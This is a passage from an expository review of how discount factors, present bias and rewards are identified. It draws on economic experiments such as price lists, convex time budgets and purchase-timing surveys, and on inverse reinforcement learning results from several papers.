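Choices between a smaller reward and a larger one a day later separate the two parameters more cleanly. Suppose a person finds 1 unit of reward today as good as 1.25 tomorrow, and 1 unit in 30 days as good as 1.01 in 31 days. The first comparison gives a βγ of 0.80. The second gives a γ of 0.99, because β applies to both dates and cancels. Dividing the first result by the second gives a β of about 0.81, and this estimate does not depend on a small term like γC.

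Exclusion restrictions detect reversals only indirectly. An analyst can set β to 1 and use one restriction to find γ and the rewards. No free parameters remain to fit a second restriction, so if it fails, the analyst can reconcile the two by lowering β. But the second restriction could also fail because it is false, and the analyst would then mistake a bad assumption for present bias.

Reversals can have other causes. Abbring and colleagues point out that the reversal in Thaler's apple example need not come from present bias if rewards change over time. Someone who is hungry today may want an apple now and have no reason to expect to be hungry in a year. A shortage of cash can likewise cause reversals in choices about money.

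Random noise can also produce reversals. Suppose a person with no present bias chooses the larger, later reward 70 percent of the time, both in advance and when the sooner reward is available at once. If the noise is independent each time, they will plan to wait but then take the sooner reward 21 percent of the time, and they will make the opposite switch just as often. Present bias makes the first switch more common than the second, so a researcher has to count both.

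Pooling data from different people can also create false evidence of present bias. Suppose two exponential discounters have γ values of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average weight is 0.60 on the next period and 0.45 on the one after. An analyst who treated these averages as one person's weights would report a γ of 0.75 and a β of 0.80, although neither person is present-biased. Averaging exponential discounters can even reproduce the hyperbolic formula exactly, which for k = 1 requires values of γ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, because neither of these two people would ever reverse a choice, apart from noise.

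### Paying to have fewer options

Sophisticated people may also reveal present bias by paying to remove options from their own future. If the gym in the example offered a contract that forced members to exercise, the sophisticated person would sign it and pay up to 1 more than the normal price, because the plan is worth 1 to them before they buy. The naive person would refuse to pay anything extra because they expect to exercise anyway, and so would the resolute person, who really will exercise.

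An ordinary membership doesn't have this effect, because it leaves members free to go home. The sophisticated person in the example is the only one who doesn't buy one. This makes gym data easy to misread. Abbring and colleagues cite a 2006 study, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, as evidence for sophisticated present bias. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) cites the same study as evidence that people make plans and then abandon them, which is what naive people do.

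A binding contract can appeal to people for reasons besides the restriction it imposes. A personal trainer who gets a client out of bed at six also teaches them how to exercise, and a locked savings account may pay more interest. The best evidence that people want the restriction itself is therefore that they pay for a contract that offers nothing else.

People who refuse such a contract may still be present-biased. Naive people see no need for it, and sophisticated people may want to stay flexible. Like the women who might get no job offer, sophisticated people lose something whenever an option disappears, so they would accept the restriction only if it prevented enough bad choices to make up for the loss.

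Abbring and colleagues consider people's willingness to restrict their own choices a promising way to identify present bias. As far as they knew, no one had yet used it formally to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

### Learning rewards from people who give in to temptation

Evans and colleagues built a reward learner that accounts for present bias and false beliefs. In their main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut shop can be tempting at close range but worse overall than a vegetarian cafe.

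One simulated person, Alice, takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in, as a naive hyperbolic discounter would. Another, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the shop because she is sophisticated and knows she would give in.

The algorithm represents each possible person as a combination of rewards, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a value of k, a noise level and a type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). It starts with equal probabilities across a limited range of values, calculates how likely each combination is to produce the observed route, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the combinations together.

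It infers from Alice's route that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut shop, because she set out for it, but not enough more to walk past the shop.

A harder test used three trips by the same person, who ate at the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior gives high noise a lower probability.

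Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. That is close to the algorithm's 0.59, but too close to an even split to show that people lean towards the cafe. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the person liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's. In a third experiment, 71 people without that evidence gave explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

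Agreement with human judges is weak evidence that an inference is right, because the judges can't observe the person's rewards either. Evans and colleagues call for other standards. The grid design also makes inference easier than it would be from an exercise log, because a restaurant has the same rewards whichever way the person approaches it. Different routes therefore change the delay without changing the rewards, which in effect provides exclusion restrictions.

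The 2019 paper on system 1 and system 2 explains temptation by modelling two systems with separate rewards and discount factors, rather than one person whose preferences change over time. System 1 is fast and gets a reward of 1 from a donut and 0 from a kale smoothie. System 2 plans, and gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the smoothie. System 2 makes the choice, but it incurs a control cost equal to ψ times whatever system 1 loses.

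If the snack is for now, choosing kale is worth 1 − ψ and choosing the donut is worth −1, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is 2 or less. If the snack is for later, both systems discount it, but system 1 discounts it more steeply and the control cost shrinks. In the paper's experiment, γ is 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, and ψ is 5. With those numbers, the person would choose the donut for now or for the next period, but kale for any later period.

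The experiment simulated people walking 50 noisy routes from each free square of a grid that contained one donut and one smoothie. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that these people liked donuts, because those who started near the donut ate it. A designer who relied on this result would offer them a donut rather than nothing, even though system 2 gives the donut a reward of −1. Two-system learners with the right assumptions correctly inferred that the donut appealed only to system 1.

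The paper's model has a naive and a sophisticated version, which differ in whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it. A learner that assumed the naive version misread simulated people who followed the sophisticated one, but a learner that assumed the sophisticated version still got the order of preferences right for people who followed the naive one.

All the learners in this experiment received the true discount factors, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have separated time preference from rewards. It also treats system 2's rewards as what the person really wants, which assumes that giving in to temptation is an error.

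Skalse and Abate list two later reward-learning papers that used hyperbolic discounting, from 2019 and 2022. They note that neither these papers nor Evans and colleagues formally worked out which rewards the data can determine, which their own theorems address. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) studies a machine that interacts with a simulated person, rather than only observing them, without knowing the person's k. The machine discounts exponentially, at 0.95 a period. When k is 2 or more, the person follows a time-inconsistent route, and when it is 0.5 or less, the person wants the same route as the machine. The machine could therefore learn little more from the route alone than whether k is large or small.

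## Experiments with dated payoffs

Researchers can study time preference by setting the dates of payoffs themselves, instead of inferring it from whatever people happen to do. In the most common experiment, participants work down a list of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. One row might offer $100 today or $110 in a year, the next $100 today or $120 in a year, and so on. If a participant switches to the later payment when it reaches $150, $100 now is worth about as much to them as $150 in a year.

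The simplest estimate of γ from this is 100 / 150, or 0.67 a year. But this assumes that the last $50 is worth as much to the person as any other $50. If the reward from money is instead the square root of the amount, $100 brings a reward of 10 and $150 a reward of 12.25, so γ is 10 / 12.25, or 0.82. An impatient person who values every dollar equally and a more patient one who cares less about each extra dollar would switch at the same row.

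Economists call this diminishing value of money "utility curvature". Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, stress that the discount rate applies to dated flows of utility, not of money. Treating the two as the same makes people look more impatient than they are if money has diminishing value for them. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) note in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that price lists often give annual discount rates above 100 percent, and this error may partly explain why. In theory, curvature should hardly matter for sums this small, because they barely change anyone's wealth, but experiments often find a lot of it.

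### Measuring curvature with gambles

One remedy is to measure curvature in a separate task. Suppose a participant finds a 50 percent chance of $100 as good as $25 for certain. If they maximise expected reward, the reward from $25 must be half the reward from $100. A square-root reward function fits, since √25 is 5 and √100 is 10. The researcher can then use this function to correct the same person's γ from 0.67 to 0.82.

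In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) jointly estimated utility curvature and discounting for 253 adults in Denmark. Each participant chose between dated payments and also between lotteries. Assuming linear utility, the researchers estimated an annual discount rate of 25.1 percent. With the curvature from the lotteries, the estimate was 10.1 percent, which raises the annual discount factor γ from 0.80 to 0.91.

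This correction works only if people value money the same way when choosing between lotteries as when choosing between dates.

### Letting people split the money

Andreoni and Sprenger measured curvature from the dated choices themselves. A price list makes participants take all the money at one date, but someone who values each extra dollar less than the last would rather have some at both. In their method, the convex time budget, each participant divides 100 tokens between a sooner date and a later one, when each token is usually worth more.

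Suppose the reward from c dollars is c to the power a, where a lower a means more curvature. If the later date is d days after the sooner one, γ is a daily discount factor, and a token is worth (1 + r) times as much at the later date, the best division satisfies

ln(sooner payment / later payment) = −[ln(1 + r) + d ln γ] / (1 − a)

If the sooner date is today, the bracket also contains ln β. Changing the exchange rate reveals a, changing the delay reveals γ, and moving the sooner date to today reveals β.

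Suppose a student faces a delay of 70 days. When tokens are worth 20 cents at both dates, she takes $10.48 sooner and $9.52 later. When the sooner tokens are worth 16 cents and the later ones are still worth 20, 1 + r is 1.25, and she takes $7.49 sooner and $10.64 later. The left side of the equation falls by 0.447 while ln(1 + r) rises by 0.223, so 1 / (1 − a) is 2 and a is 0.5. Her first division then implies that a reward 70 days later counts for 0.953 of the same reward at the sooner date, which is a γ of about 0.78 a year.

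In the experiment, 97 students in San Diego each made 45 such divisions, at annual interest rates from zero to about 1,300 percent. The sooner date was the same day, a week later or five weeks later. Andreoni and Sprenger tried to make the two payments equally convenient and equally certain to arrive. Every payment, even one for the same day, went to the student's locked campus mailbox. Every student got a $5 thank-you payment on each date, so taking all the money on one date didn't save a trip to the bank. Students addressed their own envelopes and could call the professor if a cheque went missing, and 97 percent said they trusted that the money would come.

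The students' estimated annual discount rate was about 30 percent, and a was 0.92, which means utility was close to linear. More than a third of them never split a budget. The estimate of β was 1.004 with a standard error of 0.002, so they showed no sign of present bias.

The estimates of a and γ depend on what the researcher assumes about students' other spending. If a student has no other spending and takes $20 sooner and nothing later, she seems not to mind uneven spending. If she also spends $200 from other sources at each date, her totals are $220 and $200, which are nearly even, so the same choice is consistent with much stronger curvature. When Andreoni and Sprenger assumed no other spending, they estimated a discount rate of 37 percent and an a of 0.90. When they added the $7.05 a day that students reported spending, the estimates fell to 25 percent and 0.71. We can't tell from the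 data which total the students had in mind, but β stayed close to 1 under both assumptions.

The same students also completed price lists and gambles. The price lists gave a median discount rate of 137 percent when utility was assumed to be linear, and 33 percent after correcting for the curvature measured in the gambles. The median from the convex budgets was 41 percent, so the gambles gave a reasonable correction for the group, but they seem to have been little use for individuals. A student's curvature in the gambles had almost no correlation with their curvature in the budgets (0.07), and it didn't predict how far the price lists had overstated their impatience. Curvature in the budgets had a correlation of −0.74 with this overstatement, but some of that could be an artefact, because the discount rates used to measure the overstatement came from the same budgets.

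Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, suggest a reason for the mismatch. When they varied the chance that each dated payment would arrive, participants seemed to like certainty for its own sake. This can make people turn down gambles even if every dollar is worth the same to them, and a researcher would mistake their caution for curvature.

### Making utility cancel out

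Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, avoid the problem by keeping the amount of money the same and changing only how long people receive it. A participant chooses between an extra weekly payment for the first part of a year and the same weekly payment for the rest of it. The researcher moves the dividing week, s, until the two are equally good. If w_j is the weight on week j and u is the reward from one payment, then

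(w₁ + … + w_s) × u = (w_{s+1} + … + w₅₂) × u

Since u is on both sides, it cancels, so the first s weeks must have half the year's total weight. Someone who doesn't discount would choose s = 26, and an impatient person would choose a smaller s. Dividing each half in the same way gives quarters and then eighths, which show how the weight is spread over the year without assuming any formula for discounting.

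The results came from 97 students in Rotterdam, after the researchers dropped seven with erratic answers. On average, the first eighth of the weight took up 5.55 weeks and the last eighth took up 7.5 weeks. A week near the end of the year therefore had about 0.74 (5.55 / 7.5) times the weight of a week near the start. The middles of the two periods are about 45 weeks apart, so γ is about 0.70 a year, which is an annual discount rate of about 42 percent. Attema and colleagues report the rate as 35 percent because they use continuous compounding.

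This calculation is sensitive to small differences in the answers. Participants could choose only whole weeks, but if the first eighth had been just half a week longer, the annual rate would have been about 28 percent instead of 42. The median student divided the year at 25.5 weeks, almost where someone who doesn't discount would divide it.

The method also assumes that a payment in one week doesn't change the value of payments in other weeks. Attema and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways. One test rejected it, though the answers of 80 of the 97 students were within a week of what the assumption implies. None of the payments was immediate, so the experiment could not detect present bias. Streams of payments are also a more natural way to think about a salary than about a single event such as an operation.

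Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, later used the method in home interviews with a representative sample in France. The median discount rate was only 6.5 percent for money and 2.2 percent for health. Because the method cancels out curvature, this difference can't arise from the value of extra health diminishing at a different rate from the value of extra money, as it could with an ordinary price list.

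A related approach keeps the payoff the same and varies its probability. If an 80 percent chance of a prize today is as good as the same prize for certain in a year, γ is 0.8 and the value of the prize cancels again. In *Time for Tea*, Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues developed a measure they call risk equivalents and used it in India for both money and tea. This kind of comparison reintroduces risk, so a simple version would again confound a liking for certainty with time preference.

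### Why work may be better than money

Besides curvature, another problem with money is that people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 10 percent a year should choose $115 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are, because they could borrow $100 today, repay $110 from the $115 and keep $5. Their choice would then reflect the interest rate they face, not γ. Andreoni and Sprenger write that, by the same argument, it would be surprising to find any present bias over money among people with even modest access to cash.

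Some evidence suggests that participants don't think this way. Andreoni and Sprenger cite a 1999 experiment in which Coller and Williams told participants about outside interest rates and explained how to exploit them. The participants became only slightly more patient. They also cite a 2010 study by Meier and Sprenger, who found that people's credit limits, taken from their credit reports, were generally unrelated to their answers on price lists. And if the San Diego students had been comparing the experiment with a bank, few would have turned down returns above 100 percent a year, as the median student did on the price lists. People may well treat an experimental payment as money they will spend when it arrives, but a researcher can't count on that, especially when measuring a small present bias.

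Work is harder to shift between dates than money, because people can't borrow finished work. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had students at Berkeley transcribe blurry Greek letters and play parts of Tetris games. The students first divided these tasks between two future dates a week apart. When the first date arrived, they divided them again, knowing that either decision might count. Comparing the two decisions tests directly for a preference reversal, since the only change is that some of the work is now immediate.

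When the first date arrived, the students assigned about 9 percent fewer tasks to it than they had earlier. The estimated β was about 0.89 for work, compared with 0.97 in a companion experiment with money. Students who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to choose a commitment that favoured their earlier decision. This makes it less likely that they had simply changed their minds about how dull the tasks were, because someone who had learned more about the tasks would want the later decision to count.

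An online experiment in 2026 found a larger bias. Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, which implied a β between 0.70 and 0.79. When asked to predict their choices, they expected a drop of only 10 percent, so they were partly naive about their bias.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else. Researchers also seem to have been somewhat more likely to report results showing present bias. Correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards, so the gap in any one pair of experiments may overstate the true difference.

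Imai and colleagues also found that, in studies with money, β depended on how long participants waited for the supposedly immediate payment. *How Soon is Now?* tested this directly with 494 people in Kenya. Some received their same-day payments right after the session and others at the end of the business day. Participants showed present bias, with a β of about 0.9, only when the money came right away. Andreoni and Sprenger may therefore have missed present bias because their mailbox payments arrived some hours after the decision. If a few hours' delay removes present bias over money, then "the present" in a model of these choices is much shorter than a day.

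Even the experiments with work may understate present bias. Researchers usually collect many choices from each person but carry out only one, drawn at random, so each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or just before starting, and included a decision that was certain to take effect. Present bias was far greater for that decision. People may be less tempted to put off work when their choice is unlikely to take effect than when they are really about to start.

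### Asking when people would buy

The experiments so far measure discounting with one kind of payoff, and the researcher has to assume that the same discounting applies to another. Dubé, Hitsch and Jindal (2014) instead estimated discounting and rewards together, for the product they were interested in. They added dates to a common marketing survey in which people choose between hypothetical products with different features and prices. Respondents saw what Blu-ray players would cost now and in later periods and said when they would buy one, if at all.

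The researchers can separate γ from rewards because they set the future prices themselves. In a shop, today's price is often the best predictor of next year's, so a low price today changes both the cost of buying now and what people expect if they wait. In a survey, researchers can change next year's price while keeping today's the same, which provides an exclusion restriction that holds by design.

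A simplified version has only two years. Let W be the value of owning a player, counted from the date of purchase, and let m be the reward a person gives up for each dollar they spend. If never buying has a reward of zero, the log-odds are

buying now rather than never: W − m × (price now)

buying next year rather than never: γ × [W − m × (price next year)]

Suppose adding $10 to today's price lowers the first log-odds by 0.20, and adding $10 to next year's price lowers the second by 0.14. The first drop is 10m and the second is γ × 10m, so γ is 0.14 / 0.20, or 0.70. With m known, the first line also gives W. Neither step requires a guess about how much people like Blu-ray players.

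Adding a third year to the survey makes it possible to test for present bias. With a constant γ of 0.70, an extra $10 should lower the log-odds of buying by 0.14 if it falls in the second year and by 0.098 if it falls in the third. If β is 0.80 and γ is 0.875, the second-year effect is the same, but the third-year effect is about 0.12. The survey can thus estimate the weight on each year separately, as the Rotterdam experiment did for weeks.

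In both their surveys, Dubé and colleagues found that people took future prices into account but discounted them at an average of 43 percent a year. Discount rates differed widely between individuals, and there was little evidence of hyperbolic discounting. These rates matter to a manufacturer planning price cuts because only patient customers wait for the cuts.

Nobody in the surveys had to buy anything, so respondents may have overstated how much they wanted a product. If they exaggerated equally for every date, this would raise W in the example but would not change γ. For instance, if hypothetical prices mattered only half as much as real ones in both years, the ratio would still be 0.70. The estimate is wrong if the exaggeration depends on the date. For example, respondents who study today's price and skim the later ones will look impatient. So will those who don't believe the survey's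 future prices, or who expect a dollar to matter less to them next year because they will earn more.

Paying people for real would solve some of this, but researchers can't easily arrange for a product to be sold at dozens of different prices over several years. Real payment is also a matter of degree. In Rotterdam, the researchers drew one student at random in each session and carried out one of that student's choices, so most students received only their participation fee.

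### How much the method matters

The table puts the main estimates on an annual scale. The figures for the San Diego students and the French sample are medians.

| Participants | Method | Annual discount rate | Annual γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego students (Andreoni and Sprenger) | Price list, linear utility | 137% | 0.42 |
| Same students | Price list, corrected with gambles | 33% | 0.75 |
| Same students | Convex time budgets | 41% | 0.71 |
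| Danish adults (Andersen and colleagues) | Price list, linear utility | 25% | 0.80 |
| Same adults | Price list, corrected with gambles | 10% | 0.91 |
| Rotterdam students (Attema and colleagues) | Utility cancelled out | 42% | 0.70 |
| French adults (Attema and colleagues) | Utility cancelled out, money | 6.5% | 0.94 |
| Survey respondents (Dubé and colleagues) | Purchase timing | 43% | 0.70 |

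Correcting for curvature greatly changes the discount rates estimated for the same people. But the choice of method doesn't explain all the variation between studies. Price lists with linear utility gave discount rates of 137 percent in San Diego and 25 percent in Denmark, while methods that cancel utility out gave 42 percent in Rotterdam and 6.5 percent in France. In both pairs, the higher rate comes from students, who may be more impatient than other adults or shorter of cash. The experiments also differed in their payments and delays.

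Two methods can also agree on average but disagree about individuals. Attema and colleagues gave the Rotterdam students a second set of questions that used gambles to correct for curvature. Both methods gave about the same average discount rate, but the correlation between students' impatience under the two methods was only about 0.25. For the San Diego students, the correlation between price lists and convex budgets was 0.42. A system that needs one person's γ should therefore not rely on a single short test, even if the test gives sensible averages.

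### Simple rules instead of discounting

Participants might also answer without discounting. For example, someone might take the later payment whenever it is at least $10 larger. They would be on the borderline between $20 now and $30 in a year, and also between $100 now and $110 in a year. A researcher who assumed that they were discounting would infer a γ of 0.67 from the first choice and 0.91 from the second.

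Some results exclude the crudest decision rules. The San Diego students responded to both the interest rate and the delay, putting more tokens on the later date when the rate was higher and fewer when the delay was longer. In the budgets that Andreoni and Sprenger checked for inconsistency, only 8 of the 97 students ever responded to a higher interest rate by taking more money sooner.

People may choose between dated payments without discounting them. *Money Earlier or Later?* (Ericson et al., 2015) compared standard discounting formulas with a simple model in which people weigh the absolute and percentage differences between two payments against the differences between their dates. The simple model was better at predicting choices that had not been used to fit the models. Discounting formulas can still summarise such choices, but the discount factor γ they give may depend on the amounts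 and dates in the questions.

This matters most when an analyst estimates γ from one kind of choice and applies it to another. A rule for comparing two dollar amounts has no obvious counterpart in a choice between a tiring hour at the gym and an evening at home. For that choice, an experiment with dated effort is probably a better guide than one with money, and an experiment that varies when the benefits of exercise arrive would be better still.

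## What remains unknown about rewards once discounting is known

Even when γ is known exactly, the recipe for inferring rewards gives a single answer only because it sets the reward of the reference action to zero in every state. In Abbring and Daljord's labour example, this means that staying out of work gives a novice the same reward as a seasoned worker. That may be false, since seasoned workers might receive a pension or enjoy their standing even in a year off.

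Choices at one γ can't reveal this because of potential shaping, which does damage even when γ is right. The shaping adds

φ(x) − γ E[φ(x′)]

to the reward of every action in state x, for any choice of φ (with its sign reversed from the earlier formula). This raises the values of all those actions by the same φ(x), so no choice changes. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a known γ and a given environment, no other change to the rewards has this property.

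In the labour example, γ is 0.8. Let φ be 1 for seasoned workers and 0 for everyone else. A learning worker who works becomes seasoned with probability 0.75, so her reward from work falls by 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, to −1.1. Seasoned workers now get 0.7 from working and 0.6 from staying out, instead of 0.5 and 0. With these rewards, women dislike work more while they are learning, but they enjoy being seasoned whether or not they work. Setting φ to −1 for seasoned workers reverses these changes, raising a learning worker's reward from work to 0.1.

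The table shows how often learning workers would work under each set of rewards if they had a different γ.

| Rewards | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 45% | 38% |
| φ = 1 for seasoned workers | 56% | 36% | 25% |
| φ = −1 for seasoned workers | 56% | 54% | 52% |

All three sets of rewards fit the behaviour of women with a γ of 0.8, but their predictions differ for everyone else. With larger values of φ, the last column could contain any percentage.

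That column also applies to women whose true γ is 0.8, if work stops affecting experience. The earlier prediction of 38 percent for this case is therefore reliable only if both γ and the reward for staying out are right. The effect of the permanent bonus for seasoned workers is safer to predict, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues' result implies. The bonus raises the share of learning workers who work to 69 percent under all three sets of rewards.

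### Planning with someone else's discounting

Software that plans for a person may discount differently from that person, perhaps because its designer doesn't want it to copy the person's present bias. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about this situation for problems that have a limited number of states and always end within a limited number of steps. The person may be resolute, naive or sophisticated, and chooses by a softmax rule. The person's discount weights can follow any pattern in which the present has a weight of 1 and all other weights are from 0 to 1.

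Theorem 9 covers nearly every such environment, because it requires only that the person's actions affect their chance of reaching at least one state before the end. If the person and the planner put different weights on the next period, then for any true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the planner. If the planner discounts exponentially, the two reward functions also have different optimal policies.

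Theorem 8 only requires the two discount functions to give different weights at some delay smaller than the number of states, but it guarantees a problem in just one specially chosen environment. For example, an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.8 and a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.25 give the next period the same weight but differ slightly on the one after. Theorem 9 doesn't apply to this pair, but Theorem 8 does if there are at least three states.

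The gym example can illustrate the difficulty. The naive person there has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Going home is worth zero, and two quite different sets of rewards fit this person's behaviour:

| Rewards | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefit of exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alternative | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Buying the membership looks worth 1 under either set of rewards. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −1 under either set (−16 + 30/2, or −2 + 2/2), so they tend to go home. If a planner with a γ of 0.9 takes over, exercising is worth 11 under the original rewards (−16 + 0.9 × 30), and the planner sends the person to the gym. Under the alternative rewards, exercising is worth −0.2 (−2 + 0.9 × 2), so the planner buys a membership but never sends the person to the gym.

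### How worrying is the worst case?

The alternative rewards are implausible, because hardly anyone enjoys paying for a gym membership. In this example, knowing that paying has a reward of −1 is enough to rule out everything but the original rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, but not that it is plausible or that planning with it would leave the person much worse off. A designer who knows something about the rewards may therefore be in a better position than the theorems suggest.

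But the designer has to know something, because an algorithm won't necessarily avoid the absurd set. A common linear-programming method, which Yao and colleagues take as one of their starting points, penalises the total size of the rewards. That total is 47 for the original rewards and 5 for the absurd set, so this penalty would favour the absurd set.

### Seeing the same rewards twice

Cao and colleagues propose observing two agents with the same rewards but different known discount factors, or observing behaviour under the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments. At most one reward function then fits both sets of observations, apart from a constant added to every reward.

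Suppose the observer of the labour market finds a second group of women with the same rewards and a γ of 0.5. Learning workers in this group work 45 percent of the time, which rules out the other two rows of the first table. The observer can also work out the rewards directly. Let a be how much more being a learning worker is worth than being a novice for a woman with a γ of 0.8, and let b be the same quantity for a woman with a γ of 0.5.

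Novices' log-odds of working are −0.2553 in the patient group and −0.4486 in the impatient one. Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards. Working gives a novice a 0.75 chance of moving up, so

0.1933 = 0.75 × (0.8a − 0.5b)

and 0.8a − 0.5b is 0.2577. A second equation comes from how often the women stay out. The gain from being free to work, −ln p_K, is higher for learning workers than for novices, by 0.2447 in the patient group and 0.1027 in the impatient one. A learning worker who stays out has an even chance of keeping her level, so

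a − b = (0.2447 − 0.1027) + 0.5 × (0.8a − 0.5b) = 0.2709

Solving the two equations gives a = 0.41 and b = 0.14. Putting a back into the value equation shows that staying out has the same reward for novices and learning workers, which the observer previously had to assume.

The last step of the solution divides by the difference between the two discount factors, which is 0.3. If the factors had been 0.80 and 0.79, it would have divided by 0.01, and small errors in the choice probabilities would have had thirty times the effect. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general. Two discount factors that differ only slightly are enough in theory but may be useless with real data.

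A change of environment can also help distinguish the original rewards from the alternatives. If work stopped affecting experience, the observer could measure how often learning workers still worked. A share of 38 percent would support the original rewards, and 25 or 52 percent would support one of the alternatives.

Even a single group in a single environment can be enough if the observer sees the last period, knows what follows it and can assume that rewards don't change over time. Women's choices in the last year reveal the reward of working minus that of staying out. Their choices the year before also reflect how much they value being seasoned in the last year, including any reward for staying out. Cao and colleagues prove a general version, which requires that people's actions can sufficiently vary the time they spend in each state. However, the observer must see the last period. Liu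 and Lin's method can find γ without it, but potential shaping then remains possible because the unknown later values can absorb any φ.

### How much variety is enough?

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this remedy into a test. The analyst arranges the discount factors and transition probabilities in a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With two experts, the rewards are unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states.

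The test is simpler when the two experts share an environment and differ only in γ. For any assignment of numbers to states, the experts' actions must be able to change the expected number in the next period, unless every state has the same number. The labour example passes because working always improves a woman's chances of being at a higher level.

Rewards cannot be identified from an exercise log that records the weather. If rainy days are coded as 1 and dry days as 0, tomorrow's expected value is the same whatever the person does today. Rolland and colleagues prove that when actions don't affect a variable like this, no number of experts can identify the rewards. Someone may love sunny days whether or not they exercise, but their exercise choices will never show it.

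A planner may not need the missing information. For example, if it can't change the weather, it doesn't need to know how much the person likes the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when the learned rewards are good enough for a particular new environment. They require that observing another expert there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further.

In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid in a wind that it can't control. After four experts had been observed, each in a different pattern of wind, observing more revealed nothing new, and the learned rewards gave the right policy for any other pattern. In another simulation, a firm invests while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed, but the learned rewards still predicted the firm's behaviour when the variation was at least 15 times larger than in either training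 environment. When the analyst also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities, including sales and investment, the simulated data identified the weights exactly.

With real data, analysts must estimate the transition probabilities, and tiny errors can make a matrix that fails the test appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which the matrix must pass, and this margin grows with the error in the estimates.

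### When the discount factors are unknown too

All these results assume the discount factors are known. Yao and colleagues used simulated experts who share a reward function to test whether an observer can infer the discount factors too.

In the simplest of Yao and colleagues' three simulated domains, an agent can try to go straight to a reward of 10, with a 95 percent chance of getting there at each attempt. It can also try to collect a smaller reward on the way, either 6 with a 90 percent chance of success or 7 with a 60 percent chance. The experts had discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and checked whether any reward function could reproduce all the experts' choices.

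With three experts, only the true combination worked, both in this domain and in the other two. Each new expert adds one unknown value per state but one equation for every action in every state, so the equations soon outnumber the unknowns.

With only two experts in the simple domain, every pair of different discount factors could explain the experts' behaviour, each with its own reward function. Yao and colleagues then used these reward functions to plan in 100 random variations of the domain. Planning with about 40 percent of the reward functions achieved, on average, less than half the value of planning with the true rewards.

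The result for three experts depends on knowing their choice probabilities exactly. With sampling error, the observer would have to accept approximate fits, as Yao and colleagues' practical algorithms already do, and more combinations would fit. In the simple domain, one of these algorithms estimated the three discount factors at 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. The estimates are in the right order, but the first two are much too high, and the learned rewards lost about 21 percent of the achievable value. In another domain, the same algorithm also overestimated the discount factors but lost only about 4 percent. A wrong γ can therefore do little harm, but the observer can't tell from the fit whether the harm is small.

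### Do people share rewards?

Simulated experts share a reward function because the researchers give them one. Yao and colleagues suggest that intensive-care teams may also share one, even though they differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. The teams may all want their patients to recover and differ only in how much they prioritise immediate changes. But they might also disagree about how bad it is to remove a ventilator too early, in which case their rewards would differ.

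Ana and Ben show what can go wrong. Suppose an observer knows that Ana's γ is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.8, sees only their first days, and assumes that they have the same rewards. Both have log-odds of exercising of −0.50. Let u be the reward of exercise and G the extra value of arriving fit on the second day. Exercise raises the chance of being fit by 0.5, so

Ana: −0.50 = u + 0.5 × 0.5 × G

Ben: −0.50 = u + 0.8 × 0.5 × G

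The only solution is G = 0 and u = −0.50. Ben is more patient, so if being fit were worth anything to them, he should exercise more than Ana. He doesn't, so the observer concludes that neither of them cares about fitness. In fact, G is 2 for Ana and 1.25 for Ben. If patient people instead tended to care more about fitness, the observer would overestimate its value.

The observer would detect the error with data on Ana and Ben's second days, since they choose the hill walk at different rates. With enough states and actions, the observer will usually have spare equations to test the assumption that rewards are shared. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both rewards and discount factors vary.

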